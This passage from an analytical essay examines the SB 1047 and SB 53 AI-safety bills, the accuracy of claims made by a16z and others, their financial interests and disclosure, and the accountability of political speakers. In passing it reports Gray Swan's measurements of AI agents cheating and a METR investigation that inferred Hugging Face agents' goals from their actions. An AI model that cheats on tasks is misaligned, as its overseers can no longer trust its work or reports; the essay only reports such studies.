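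Their complaint about criminal liability is also only partly fair. They say a16z warned of criminal liability without noting that it applied only to people who intentionally lie to the government. The introduction to the June transcript accurately says that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" could lead to jail for perjury. Further down the page, though, Midha talks about criminal liability for developers "when downstream users do something bad", which the bill did not impose.

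The campaign continued after the amendments. In September, 228 people signed the *Open Letter* (2024) asking Newsom to veto the bill. The signers included two a16z partners, the chief technology officer of the firm's cryptocurrency business, and Yann LeCun. The letter does not mention perjury, shutdowns or proof of safety, but it says the bill would "stifle open-source AI development", much as a16z's June letter had. That prediction still had some basis under the final text, because a developer could not safely publish the weights of a model it knew to be dangerous.

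Some signatories had clearly read the amended bill, because they objected to the phrase "reasonable care", which entered it in August. a16z left an old false claim on its website and its people kept campaigning, but this does not prove that the firm kept repeating claims that the amendments had made obsolete.

In December 2024, after the veto, the a16z partner Martin Casado still considered SB 1047 the worst of the hundreds of AI bills in the country because it made developers liable. *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) quotes him saying that this departed from "30 to 40 years of policy", though he allowed that it was "maybe" worth doing for AI. In October, Scott Kohler and Ian Klaus of the Carnegie Endowment had argued the opposite in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024), writing that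 developers already have a duty under ordinary negligence law to take reasonable care and that the bill mostly clarified how to meet it. Wiener and a16z had already argued over existing liability in their letters, so Casado was taking a side in a legal disagreement rather than ignoring a refutation.

Lovely and his co-author did not show that anyone at a16z lied. A lie requires the speaker to know that the claim is false, and Midha may have misread a bill that had changed the day before his podcast came out. Elizabeth Anderson counts it against speakers when they falsely accuse others of dishonesty, so accusers should have evidence of what the other person knew. The firm did not answer a request for comment on the article, which did not help its case.

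Lovely and his co-author make a better point about how claims spread. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford objected to the bill's "kill switch" in Fortune. Representative Nancy Pelosi cited Li and a letter from several members of Congress when she came out against the bill. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and those members in its own letter of opposition. Li's reading was defensible when she wrote, but the August amendment removed the problem, and nobody who relied on her, directly or indirectly, had to check whether her objection still applied.

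### Did the amendments vindicate the critics?

Both sides could cite the changes to the bill as proof they had been right. Opponents could say Wiener would not have rewritten sound clauses. Brookings argued that lawmakers had changed the bill partly to accommodate opposition that misrepresentations had created. Each explanation fits some of the changes.

| Change to the bill | Complaint it answered | Did the complaint describe the text correctly? |
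|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuners become responsible for their own versions (by July) | The original developer stays liable however much others alter its model | Yes |
| $10 million minimum cost for fine-tuning (August) | The fine-tuning test ignores cost | Yes |
| Confidential safety documents exempt from public records requests (August) | Competitors could obtain trade secrets | Yes |
| Lawsuits only after actual or imminent harm (August) | The state could fine a company whose model had hurt nobody | Yes |
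| Shutdown duty limited to models the developer controls (August) | Nobody can shut down downloaded copies | The text was ambiguous |
| Civil liability replaces perjury (August) | Developers could go to jail for honest mistakes | No |
| "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance" (August) | Developers must prove that no harm is possible | No |

On the last two rows, Brookings is probably right that a misreading contributed to the change, but the change wasn't necessarily a mistake. Kohler and Klaus considered the perjury penalties "arguably extraneous" and thought that unfamiliar legal language had helped make the bill a target for criticism. "Reasonable care" was the more familiar standard, so a company's lawyers could advise on it with more confidence.

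A legislator may also sensibly drop a harmless clause because it is frightening people, so an amendment does not prove that a bill's critics were right. The August amendment does not prove Y Combinator right about perjury, nor does the switch to "reasonable care" prove a16z right about certainty.

a16z can take some credit for the fine-tuning minimum, the clearer shutdown clause and the protection of confidential documents, because its August letter had complained about all three and lawmakers changed them within weeks. Others had raised some of the same problems, so the letter may not have been decisive.

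### "Now solved"

Before SB 1047 existed, a16z had made a plainer factual error in statements to governments. People call neural networks "black boxes" because an engineer can look up every number in one and still not know why it gave a particular answer. In 2023 the firm told a House of Lords committee that recent advances had "resolved this issue". The same sentence appeared that November in an open letter to President Biden, signed by Andreessen, Horowitz, LeCun and the game programmer John Carmack, among others.

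Casado repeated the claim in his own name on 6 December 2023, at a US Senate forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023), he wrote that recent advances by the industry "have now solved this problem, ensuring the integrity of open source code models". He began the statement by complaining that people who predict human extinction offer "minimal or no data", and he asked for "factual, data-driven analysis".

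The claim mattered because Casado's case for open models depended on the black-box problem having a solution. He argued that open-source software is safe because huge numbers of people can inspect it and find the flaws. That works for ordinary code, where a programmer can point to the faulty line. An open-weight model is mostly a file of billions of numbers, and nobody who downloads it can tell from reading them how the model will behave. Open release helps by letting more researchers test and study a model, but the comparison with ordinary software works only if people can understand what they are inspecting.

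It did not have one. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what happens inside neural networks. In October 2023 Anthropic reported that it could break down the activity of a tiny, single-layer model into thousands of patterns that people could recognise, such as one that responded to legal language. The result was important, but commercial models are vastly larger. In May 2024 the company found millions of such patterns in one of its commercial models, and said that finding all of them with the same method would take far more computing than training the model had. The interpretability researcher Casper reviewed the new work that month, and readers of his post were still debating whether the approach was robust.

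According to Lovely and his co-author, the head of Google DeepMind's team in this field called a16z's claim "massively against the scientific consensus". Even in 2026, METR's investigators relied on what the Hugging Face agents had written and done to work out the agents' goals.

By June 2024 both Casado and Carmack had admitted on social media that the claim was false, and Carmack said he had not proofread the letter. This is the most open correction that anyone connected with a16z made in any of these disputes, and Casado deserves credit for it. But Lovely and his co-author report that Casado still had the claim pinned to his Twitter timeline months later. His Senate statement also remains online as he submitted it, so its readers will not learn that he has changed his mind.

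Andreessen, Horowitz and LeCun do not appear to have disowned the sentence. A short letter to each legislature would have been easy to write, and British parliamentary committees publish corrections to evidence. LeCun's silence is the most surprising, since he knows far more about neural networks than the other signatories named here.

Casado admitted an error, though Lovely and his co-author describe him as "confessing the lie". Carmack's explanation suggests that well-known people signed a public letter without checking a technical sentence in it. That would be less sinister than lying, but it does not explain why Casado, a computer scientist by training, made the same claim to the Senate a month later.

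### SB 53 and the predicted exodus

The firms also made predictions about the effects of SB 1047. Midha said in June 2024 that "most startups will simply have to relocate" to friendlier states or countries, and that open-source AI research in the United States would be "completely crushed". Wiener predicted that companies would stay, and wrote that "Miami and Austin are not a thing". Because the bill was vetoed, these predictions could not be tested.

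One piece of evidence suggests that the threat of SB 1047 had an effect. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of the AI company Nous Research, wrote in a message published with the veto letter that his firm had "begun the process of moving our corporate offices" out of California in response to the bill. An actual move is better evidence than a prediction, but this was one company, its founder was campaigning against the bill, and the move had only begun.

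After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report on frontier AI. Wiener drew on it for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Zeff (2025), in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, reports that it focuses on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks in their most capable models and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also gives employees protected ways to raise concerns, an idea carried over from SB 1047. The Markup (2024) had noted that the technology giants that opposed SB 1047 said little about its whistleblower protections.

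SB 53 requires no outside audits or shutdown capability, and it doesn't forbid companies from releasing dangerous models. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model that cost $200 million in computing could have brought a fine of up to $20 million if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

Industry opposition was much milder this time. Anthropic endorsed the bill and Meta called it a step in the right direction, though OpenAI argued to the governor that companies should have to comply only with federal standards. Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, called the new bill a "victory for reasonable voices". He had also made a checkable forecast, telling Transformer that he was about 75% confident Newsom would sign it by the end of September (*California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*). Newsom signed it on the 29th.

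Zeff reports that a16z published a blog post "vaguely suggesting" that some Californian bills might violate the constitutional limits on how far a state can burden interstate trade. This repeated an argument from the firm's 2024 letter. Wiener said startups were less engaged because the bill focused on the largest companies, and Y Combinator does not seem to have organised anything like its own 2024 letter.

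The quieter reaction to SB 53 is consistent with a charitable view of the earlier campaign, but it doesn't show whether a16z objected sincerely or was concerned only about its investments. That law leaves out most of what a16z had complained about, including the liability, the shutdown duty and the rules on fine-tuning. A firm that sincerely objected to those provisions would have protested less the second time. So would a firm concerned only about its investments, because the new law costs them less.

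No exodus like the one Midha described was visible by late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were still based in San Francisco, and Google and Meta in Silicon Valley. This is only weak evidence against him, because he was talking about a stricter bill and about startups, most of which SB 53 does not cover. The companies it does cover have offices, staff and customers in California that would be expensive to leave.

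Any future departures of AI companies from California will also be hard to interpret. If the governor's 2024 count of 32 leading AI companies in the state fell to 29, ordinary turnover in the list could easily explain it. a16z itself noted that California ranked only ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, before Wiener had introduced either bill, and blamed the state's general reputation for burdensome regulation. Campaigners also proposed a one-off tax on the state's billionaires for the 2026 ballot, which gave some wealthy founders a reason to leave unrelated to AI safety.

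A fairer test would be to compare how many AI startups form in California and in other states before and after 2026, and to ask the ones that move why they did. This would test only the general claim that AI safety laws drive companies away. Midha's forecast was about SB 1047, so he could reasonably say that he never warned about SB 53.

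## What do these speakers disclose about their interests?

Anyone can check what the speakers in this dispute owned when they published each text, and what they disclosed about it there. People outside a16z can't see how much its investments influenced what it said about SB 1047 and SB 53.

### The notice under the essays

Below the manifesto, as on other pages of its site, a16z prints a disclaimer of roughly 700 words in small type. The firm states that the views are those of the individual staff member, that it has not verified information from portfolio companies, and that a list of its investments is available at another address. The list omits companies that have not given permission for disclosure, so a reader can use it to confirm that a16z owns part of a company but not to rule that out.

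Lawyers write notices like a16z's mainly to stop people from treating a blog post as investment advice. This explains why Andreessen's readers learn that a16z is a registered investment adviser but not that it owns shares in AI companies. The firm admits to "acting in its own financial interest" in one sentence, about cryptocurrency tokens. It would have met the top grade for disclosure with a sentence of the same length about AI, such as "Our funds own shares in AI companies, and the laws this essay opposes could raise those companies' costs."

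The first essay discloses a little more in its main text. In the last paragraph, Andreessen calls AI engineers heroes and writes that he and his firm are "thrilled to back as many of them as we can". Anyone who reads that far learns that he invests in AI, though not in which companies. By January 2024, a16z also had a web page that promoted the essay above a section called "The Builders: a16z's AI portfolio". Visitors to that page could easily see the connection, but people who followed a direct link to the essay or read a quotation in a newspaper would not have seen the page.

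Andreessen left out another interest that bears on the essay. He writes that he had a "front row seat" to the fights over what social media companies should remove, but does not mention there that he had been a director of Facebook, now Meta, since 2008. Meta was becoming the leading American publisher of open-weight models, and he argued that open-source AI should face "no regulatory barriers." His board seat was public, and many of his regular readers knew about it, but the essay was also meant for people in Washington and Brussels, who might not have known.

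The manifesto has no line like the one about backing engineers, so it gets only the middle grade, for a general notice. Andreessen had less reason than most writers to be shy about his interests, since the manifesto quotes Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the butcher's and baker's regard for their own interest, and describes markets as a way of putting such motives to good use. But a reader in 2023 could not check a prediction about advanced AI the way a customer can check whether bread is stale, and so had more need to know the interests of the person making it.

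Andreessen Horowitz's letter to Senator Wiener in August 2024 is much more open about the firm's interests. The second paragraph states the size of the firm's funds and says it has holdings in nearly 100 AI development companies, and much of the rest describes how the bill would raise startups' costs. The letter presents the holdings as the source of the firm's "keen insight", not as a reason for caution. It names none of the companies, even where it says that several of them have raised well over $100 million. Still, Wiener could see what kind of business was writing to him and how the bill would affect it, so the letter comes close to the top grade.

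### What a16z owned

Three months before "Why AI Will Save the World", a16z led a $150 million investment in Character.AI, which lets people design and talk to their own chatbots. The deal valued the company at $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Character.AI personalized chatbot service raises $150M at $1B valuation* (2023). ForkLog's *OpenAI Concludes Share Sale Valued at $86 Billion* reports that a16z and four other firms also bought $300 million of OpenAI shares in April 2023, at a valuation of $27 billion to $29 billion.

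a16z's purchase of OpenAI shares makes Andreessen's self-interest less clear-cut. OpenAI's chief, who had just asked the Senate for regulation, fits Andreessen's description of a "Bootlegger". If regulation had entrenched OpenAI, a16z's shares in it would probably have gained value. In opposing such rules, Andreessen was arguing against one of his firm's investments, though in favour of its many startups.

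By the time of the SB 1047 campaign, the firm had also invested in the French open-weight developer Mistral and in Elon Musk's xAI. Musk supported the bill, so a16z's investment in an AI company does not by itself predict which side that company would take. a16z's holdings as a whole still gave it a reason to oppose SB 1047, since it invests in many young companies and the bill offered them no obvious gain.

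The stakes have grown since then. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, puts OpenAI's value at about 45 times the 2023 figure. Early shareholders have gained less because each new issue of shares shrinks their portion. If a fund invested $50 million in OpenAI in April 2023, kept the shares, and saw later issues halve its portion, it would now hold shares worth about $1.1 billion. A firm that manages the fund for 20% of the profit would earn a little over $200 million.

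How much of OpenAI a16z bought in 2023, and whether it kept the shares, is not public. *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (Axios, 2026) reports that a16z invested again in March 2026, as one of about 25 institutions that together supplied $7 billion. ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, lists the data company Databricks, the legal software company Harvey and the voice company ElevenLabs among the firm's other recent holdings. It also lists Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded on the premise that making superhuman AI safe is a hard and urgent problem. The laboratory's pitch to investors starts from the worry that Andreessen called a category error.

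In 2026 SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor and Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Together the deals are worth more than $8 billion to a16z, according to The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza*, which credits Martin Casado's team with both investments. Casado is the partner who told the Senate in 2023 that researchers had solved the black-box problem.

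The firm has also raised much more money to invest. In January, Axios reported that it had raised $15 billion, after the weakest year for American venture fundraising since 2017 (*Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds*, 2026). It added a $1.1 billion fund for AI infrastructure in August (Deutscher, *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more*, 2026). In October, the firm came first in a ranking of venture investors in American AI companies (EconoTimes, *Andreessen Horowitz Leads AI Venture Ranking as Top 10 Take 60% of Points*). The ranking uses a points model and doesn't measure cash invested or profit.

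Investments made in 2023 or later account for 80% of the top 100 firms' points, so the ranking mostly reflects deals from the year of the two essays onward. The general notice has hardly changed since then, although the financial interest it covers has grown a great deal.

### What lobbying filings add

Of the activities discussed here, the law requires disclosure only of lobbying. Under federal law, a firm that employs lobbyists must report every three months which issues and bills they worked on, which parts of the government they contacted, and roughly how much the firm spent on lobbying in total. California also requires quarterly reports, in which employers of lobbyists list the bills they tried to influence.

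These filings can show that a firm lobbied on a particular bill, which is useful when the firm has not said so elsewhere. They do not have to show which side the firm took or what it told lawmakers, and they do not break down the total by bill. A firm that reports $200,000 for a quarter and lists ten bills might have spent $190,000 on one of them.

The filings also leave out much of the relevant activity in this dispute. Federal law counts someone as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client, so a founder who sometimes meets senators need not register. The federal rules also don't cover essays, podcasts or appeals to the public, such as Anjney Midha's request that listeners call their Assembly member. California does count some spending on such appeals.

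In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a critical survey of the firm's investments, Johnston (2026) estimates that a16z is spending tens of millions of dollars to influence AI policy, including money for election campaigns. Johnston works for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against what it sees as misconduct by AI companies, and calls the 18 investments in the survey the firm's "most notorious", so they are not a fair sample. Brice reported in December 2024 that Casado, of a16z, was tired of venture capitalists taking the lead in the conversation about regulation. If Johnston's estimate is even roughly right, the firm has since been heavily involved in that conversation.

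Andreessen's role as a presidential adviser brings a further kind of disclosure, which the public does not normally see. Outside experts on federal advisory committees usually report their finances to ethics officials in confidence. These reports can prevent some conflicts of interest, but they do not help readers of his interviews find out what he owns.

### Fei-Fei Li's article in Fortune

Fei-Fei Li's objections to SB 1047 carried weight because she seemed to have no commercial interest in the matter. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm ...*, Li (2024) wrote that the bill would hurt the public sector, universities and "little tech". Fortune's byline described her as a computer scientist "widely credited with being the 'Godmother of AI.'" She also had a startup, World Labs, and a16z was one of its main investors.

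Neither the byline nor the article mentions the company or the firm. Fortune states at the foot of the page that opinions in its commentary section belong to their authors. Like a16z's notice, this protects the publisher but does not reveal what the author owns. The article therefore gets the lowest grade on the disclosure test.

The omission mattered more as others passed the article on. The day after it appeared, CalChamber's *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* introduced Li as a professor and co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Nancy Pelosi's statement against the bill called her "California's top AI academic and researcher". Lovely points out in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that the congressional statements did not mention her startup's links to a16z either. Lawmakers and the public therefore heard an a16z-backed founder's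 criticism presented as purely academic.

In Li's favour, the Financial Times had reported a16z's investment in World Labs three weeks before her article, so it was already public. World Labs did not formally introduce itself until September, which may be why she left it out. Fortune's news reporters later named the company, and on the day of the veto Fortune told readers that World Labs had raised $230 million.

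World Labs might also never have fallen under the bill, since it had raised $230 million to cover all its work and the main threshold was $100 million of computing for a single model. Her direct financial interest may have been small, but readers could have judged that for themselves if she had added a sentence such as "I have founded an AI company whose investors include Andreessen Horowitz, which opposes this bill."

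"Little tech" was a slogan a16z had adopted a month earlier for its political programme. Li's use of it in quotation marks suggests that she had read or heard the firm's arguments, which is unsurprising because it had invested in her. It is not evidence that the firm wrote or requested the article, and she had published views on public funding for AI research long before a16z became her investor.

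Her later work is also hard to explain as serving an investor's interests. After the veto, she helped lead the expert group whose report Wiener used for SB 53.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Supporters of the bill had a similar problem. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation sponsored SB 1047. In July 2024 Sanjana Friedman reported in Pirate Wires that he had also co-founded Gray Swan, which tests and secures AI models. The article called Gray Swan an "AI safety compliance company" and said that its tools seemed well placed to supply the data that the bill's audits would require (Pirate Wires, 2024). The argument was that Hendrycks could have profited if the bill he had helped to bring about had become law.

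The report was right that Hendrycks had a stake in the company, and it was fair to publish it. He does not appear to have mentioned the company, which had not yet launched, in public while he was promoting the bill that spring. On that record he failed the disclosure test, as Li did a few weeks later.

He then went further than the test requires. On 25 July, nine days after the company's launch, Gray Swan (2024) announced that he would give up his entire financial stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". Fortune (2024) reports that he made the same promise on X. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten puts the equity at about $20 million. That estimate comes from a supporter of the bill, and shares in such a new company would have been hard to sell at that price, but giving them up was plainly a real sacrifice.

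Gray Swan denied that there had ever been a conflict. It said it took no position on the bill, was not an auditing company and would not become one, and would not design its products to meet the bill's requirements. The divestment was much better reassurance than the denial, because a company can change its plans. A law about AI safety might also have increased demand for Gray Swan's products even if no auditor ever used them.

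Hendrycks also had a tie to Musk's xAI, a company that the bill would probably have covered. Quach (2024), in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts to rein in technology*, described him as one of the bill's chief backers and as xAI's safety adviser. He told TIME that he held no equity in xAI and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. That removes the financial interest, but people may still feel loyal to a company they advise. a16z was an investor in xAI.

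Pirate Wires also had an interest, because its founder, Mike Solana, was an executive at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that had bought OpenAI shares in the same 2023 sale as a16z. Readers who dismissed its story for that reason would have missed an important fact, which Hendrycks himself considered serious enough to act on.

Gray Swan's interests are also relevant to its later work. Its figures for how often AI agents cheat made the worry about AI easier to test, but the company sells security products to AI developers, so it gains if they worry about their agents. Some of the developers it ranks may also be its customers. Readers can learn this from its website, but the best protection against bias would be for someone with nothing to sell to repeat the tests.

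### Charities and their donors

Friedman also reported that the Center for AI Safety had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy paid for much of the early work on AI risk. It does not profit when a safety bill passes, as an investor might when one fails. But a charity that depends on grants has a reason to keep its donors worried, and its staff might find it awkward to say that the danger was smaller than they had thought.

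Organisations that share a funder may also be less independent than they look. If one foundation funds six groups and all six endorse a bill, a reader should not count them as six separate judgments. The same applies to startups that share an investor and sign the same letter.

American charities disclose more about money than investment firms do. They must file a public tax return that lists their income and what they pay their leaders. In the essay, Andreessen claimed that people are paid to attack AI, and part of his evidence was a link to such filings for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has warned about AI for two decades. Readers cannot look up Andreessen's share of a16z's profits in the same way. The firm files a brochure about its fees and conflicts of interest with federal regulators and refers to it at the end of its notice, but the brochure is meant for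 clients.

When Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed on the grant's web page that its executive director was engaged to an OpenAI researcher's sister and lived in the same house as the researcher. This was specific enough for readers to object to those particular ties.

### "Paid to be doomers"

Andreessen argues that readers should discount what AI safety experts say because they are "paid to be doomers," and critics can easily apply the same argument to him. Jacobs wrote in the margin that the more AI succeeds, the more Andreessen gets paid, and that Andreessen never examines his own motives. The newsletter Disconnect responded to the essay by noting that a16z had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before it took up AI.

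If money is a reason for caution, Andreessen's readers have more reason for it than a typical safety researcher's readers do. A researcher might lose a salary if the public stopped worrying about AI, though a good one could probably earn more at an AI company. An investor's gains aren't capped the way a salary is. Andreessen might reply that he backs his views with his own money. That is a good reply on whether AI products will sell, because he loses money if they don't, but a weaker one on whether AI could hurt people who never bought it, because they would bear most of the harm.

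Still, neither use of the rule refutes anything. Suppose a reader thinks a new machine is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and asks two inspectors. The first, who is independent, calls safe machines safe 90% of the time and dangerous ones safe 20% of the time. If she says "safe", the reader's confidence that the machine is safe should rise to about 82% (0.9 divided by 1.1). The second, who works for the manufacturer, calls safe machines safe 95% of the time and dangerous ones safe 80% of the time. If he says "safe", the reader's confidence should rise only to about 54% (0.95 divided by 1.75).

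So the second inspector's word is worth very little, but it is not evidence that the machine is dangerous. If he hands over his measurements, somebody else can repeat them, and the reader no longer depends on his word.

A speaker's interests do not determine whether a claim in this dispute is true. a16z had an obvious interest when it complained that the July text of SB 1047 set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and it was right, as anyone could confirm from the bill. It had the same interest when it wrongly claimed that anybody who modified a covered model would be subject to the law. Andreessen's inference that AI cannot have goals because it is not alive would be just as weak if he had no money at stake, and his point that fixed costs tend to favour large companies would be just as good.

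People's beliefs can also influence how they earn their money. Someone who thinks AI will transform the world for the better is more likely to invest in it, and someone who fears it is more likely to work for a safety charity. Their opinions would then match their income even if no one had changed their mind for money. A financial stake may still make it harder for them to change their minds later, so critics can reasonably ask about it.

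After Pelosi came out against the bill, Astral Codex Ten asked whether her investments, which leaned heavily towards AI, had influenced her, and mentioned a theory that she wanted to block Wiener's career. It offered no evidence for either motive. It would have done better to criticize the reasons she had given in public, some of which were out of date by then.

### Why disclosure may not be enough

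Relying on disclosure means assuming that speakers will behave no worse after admitting an interest, and that listeners will know how much to discount what they hear. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested both assumptions in an experiment with 147 participants, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005).

Some participants had to estimate the value of the coins in a series of jars, and earned more for accurate estimates. They saw each jar only briefly and from a distance. Others acted as advisers, who could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30, and sent the estimators a suggested figure. The researchers paid some advisers for helping the estimators to be accurate. They paid the rest more when the estimators guessed too high, and told the estimators about this in only half of those cases. The averages, to the nearest dollar, were:

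| How the adviser earned money | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's final answer |
|---|---|---|
| From accurate estimates | $16 | $14 |
| From high estimates, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| From high estimates, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated, and they exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the conflict. Estimators who knew marked down the advice by about $6 instead of about $3, but the advice was $4 higher, so their answers still ended up a dollar higher than with no disclosure. They also earned less money than estimators who had not been told, and their advisers earned more.

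The researchers suggest two reasons. An adviser who expects listeners to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate. Advisers may also feel morally entitled to exaggerate because they have given fair warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), a follow-up by the same researchers, found the effect again with people who estimated house prices. It also found that people judged biased advice less unethical when the adviser had disclosed the conflict.

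Other experiments show that this does not always happen. In Sunita Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. Hendrycks's decision fits that pattern, since he gave up his stake within days of the publicity. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure worked better when listeners could penalise an adviser who had misled them.

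Readers can also overreact to a disclosure. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funding. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when they read that a company had funded the trial as when they read that the government had, and they discounted the rigorous trials as well as the sloppy ones. Someone who learns about a16z's holdings could likewise discount its better arguments about SB 1047 too heavily.

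The coin-jar experiment is hard to apply directly to Andreessen. The students who advised strangers about coins had no reputation to protect, and the researchers paid them for misleading people. Andreessen publishes under his own name and probably believes what he writes. His firm's record even points the other way, since a16z's most open statement about its holdings came in the letter to Wiener, which was also its most careful account of the bill. But one case proves little, and a lawyer signed the letter and a senator would read it, either of which would make a writer careful.

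Longer notices are unlikely to help. In its letter on SB 1047, a16z cited a study of financial reporting which found that, beyond a certain point, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. The firm used the study to argue against the bill's safety certifications, but it applies equally to a 700-word notice in small type. A one-sentence disclosure beside the claim would be easier to notice and harder to misread. Even so, readers have few ways to penalise a writer who discloses an interest and then exaggerates, other than to stop believing him.

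## What happens to such speakers when they are wrong?

Readers can stop believing a writer who gets things wrong, but accountability in Bovens's sense requires somebody who can question the speaker, judge the answers and impose consequences for bad ones. Courts, journalists, voters, officials and financial markets could each do some of this to an investor who makes false claims about AI, but in practice they have imposed only very minor consequences on such speakers.

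### What the law leaves alone

US law protects political opinion very strongly, and it also protects many false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court sided with a man who had lied about winning the Medal of Honor, and refused to treat a statement as unprotected merely because it was false. Courts can still punish fraud, perjury and defamation, but each of these involves more than a mistake. Defamation, for example, requires harm to a person's reputation, so false statements about a bill alone don't count. A public official or public figure must also prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it.

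Lobbying has similar protection. In the 1950s a group of railroads hired a publicity firm to turn the public and lawmakers against the trucking industry, and the firm passed off its material as the work of independent groups. The truckers sued under antitrust law. The Supreme Court disapproved of the deception but ruled for the railroads in 1961, because antitrust law does not govern attempts to influence legislation, even dishonest ones.

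The law imposes a few narrow duties of honesty. California forbids registered lobbyists to deceive legislators about material facts concerning a pending bill, but that rule does not cover essayists, podcast guests or founders who sign open letters, and it does not cover an honest misreading of a clause. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly lie to Congress in a committee's investigation. Casado wrongly told a forum convened by a group of senators that researchers had solved the black-box problem, but the forum was probably not such an investigation, and there is no evidence that he knew the statement was false.

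Investors face a strict rule about accuracy, but only when they are selling their services. The Securities and Exchange Commission's marketing rule bars registered investment advisers from putting untrue statements of material fact in advertisements, and requires them to be able to substantiate any material fact they state if the Commission asks. Roughly speaking, the rule defines an advertisement as a communication that offers the adviser's investment services to clients or to possible backers of its funds.

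If a16z told pension funds in a brochure for a new AI fund that AI cannot cause a catastrophe, the Commission could ask for the evidence. The rule does not apply to the same sentence in an essay about regulation, because the essay offers no investment service. The long notice beneath a16z's essays helps keep them outside the rule. This distinction makes sense for a law meant to protect investors, but it leaves out people who would suffer from a bad AI policy without having invested in anything.

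### Exposure without compulsion

Journalists and researchers cannot make anyone answer their questions. Florida once required newspapers that attacked a political candidate to print the candidate's reply, but the Supreme Court struck that law down in 1974. A state is therefore very unlikely to be able to make an investor post a correction on his firm's website. Brookings could list the misrepresentations of SB 1047 but could not make anyone withdraw them.

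Exposure works when speakers need the trust of the people who read about them, as Hendrycks did when he gave up his shares in Gray Swan. Andreessen has depended less on that trust. Critics had published objections to both of his essays by the end of 2023, and in March 2026 the White House named him to the President's science council.

Press criticism may also have had effects that outsiders can't see, for instance if editors now check an investor's claims more carefully.

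### Leading the Future and the voters

In August 2025 technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, described the PAC's aim as defeating candidates who favour stricter regulation. The PAC wants light rules and a single national standard that would override state laws like the ones Wiener wrote.

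*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that a16z, its two founders, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna had given the Leading the Future network $125 million by November 2026. The founders, Andreessen and Horowitz, each gave $25 million of their own. Leading the Future passes most of what it spends to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

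A rival network, Public First, campaigns for stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm has received $40 million from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections. According to Koltai's figures, the nonprofit has still passed about $24 million to its own super PACs. It does not have to name its donors, so the public cannot tell whose money that was. Leading the Future is more open about this, since its large donors appear in federal records.

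#### An advertisement about Palantir

The largest contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in the House of Representatives. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

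The best-known advertisement against Bores was about immigration. He had worked for Palantir, a data company that supplies software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. Think Big's advertisement claimed he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE, enabling ICE, and powering their deportations". City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reported that his campaign sent the group a letter demanding that it stop, and called the claims false and defamatory.

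Some of the background to the advertisement is accurate. Bores worked at Palantir for nearly five years and was one of a few people leading its federal government work when he left in March 2019. He says he left over the company's ICE contract, but City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026) reports that Palantir held the contract throughout his time there and that critics had been objecting to it publicly for two years when he left.

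Bores denies that he built and sold technology for ICE. He says he never worked on the ICE contract, and his campaign says he refused a request to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract. Josh Vlasto, who works with both super PACs, offered no contrary evidence in his reply, but accused Bores of hypocrisy and demanded that he publish a full account of his work. The side making an accusation should have the evidence first. "Enabling ICE" is vague enough to defend as opinion about anyone who helped run Palantir, but "building" is a factual claim, and Think Big kept airing it after Bores denied it.

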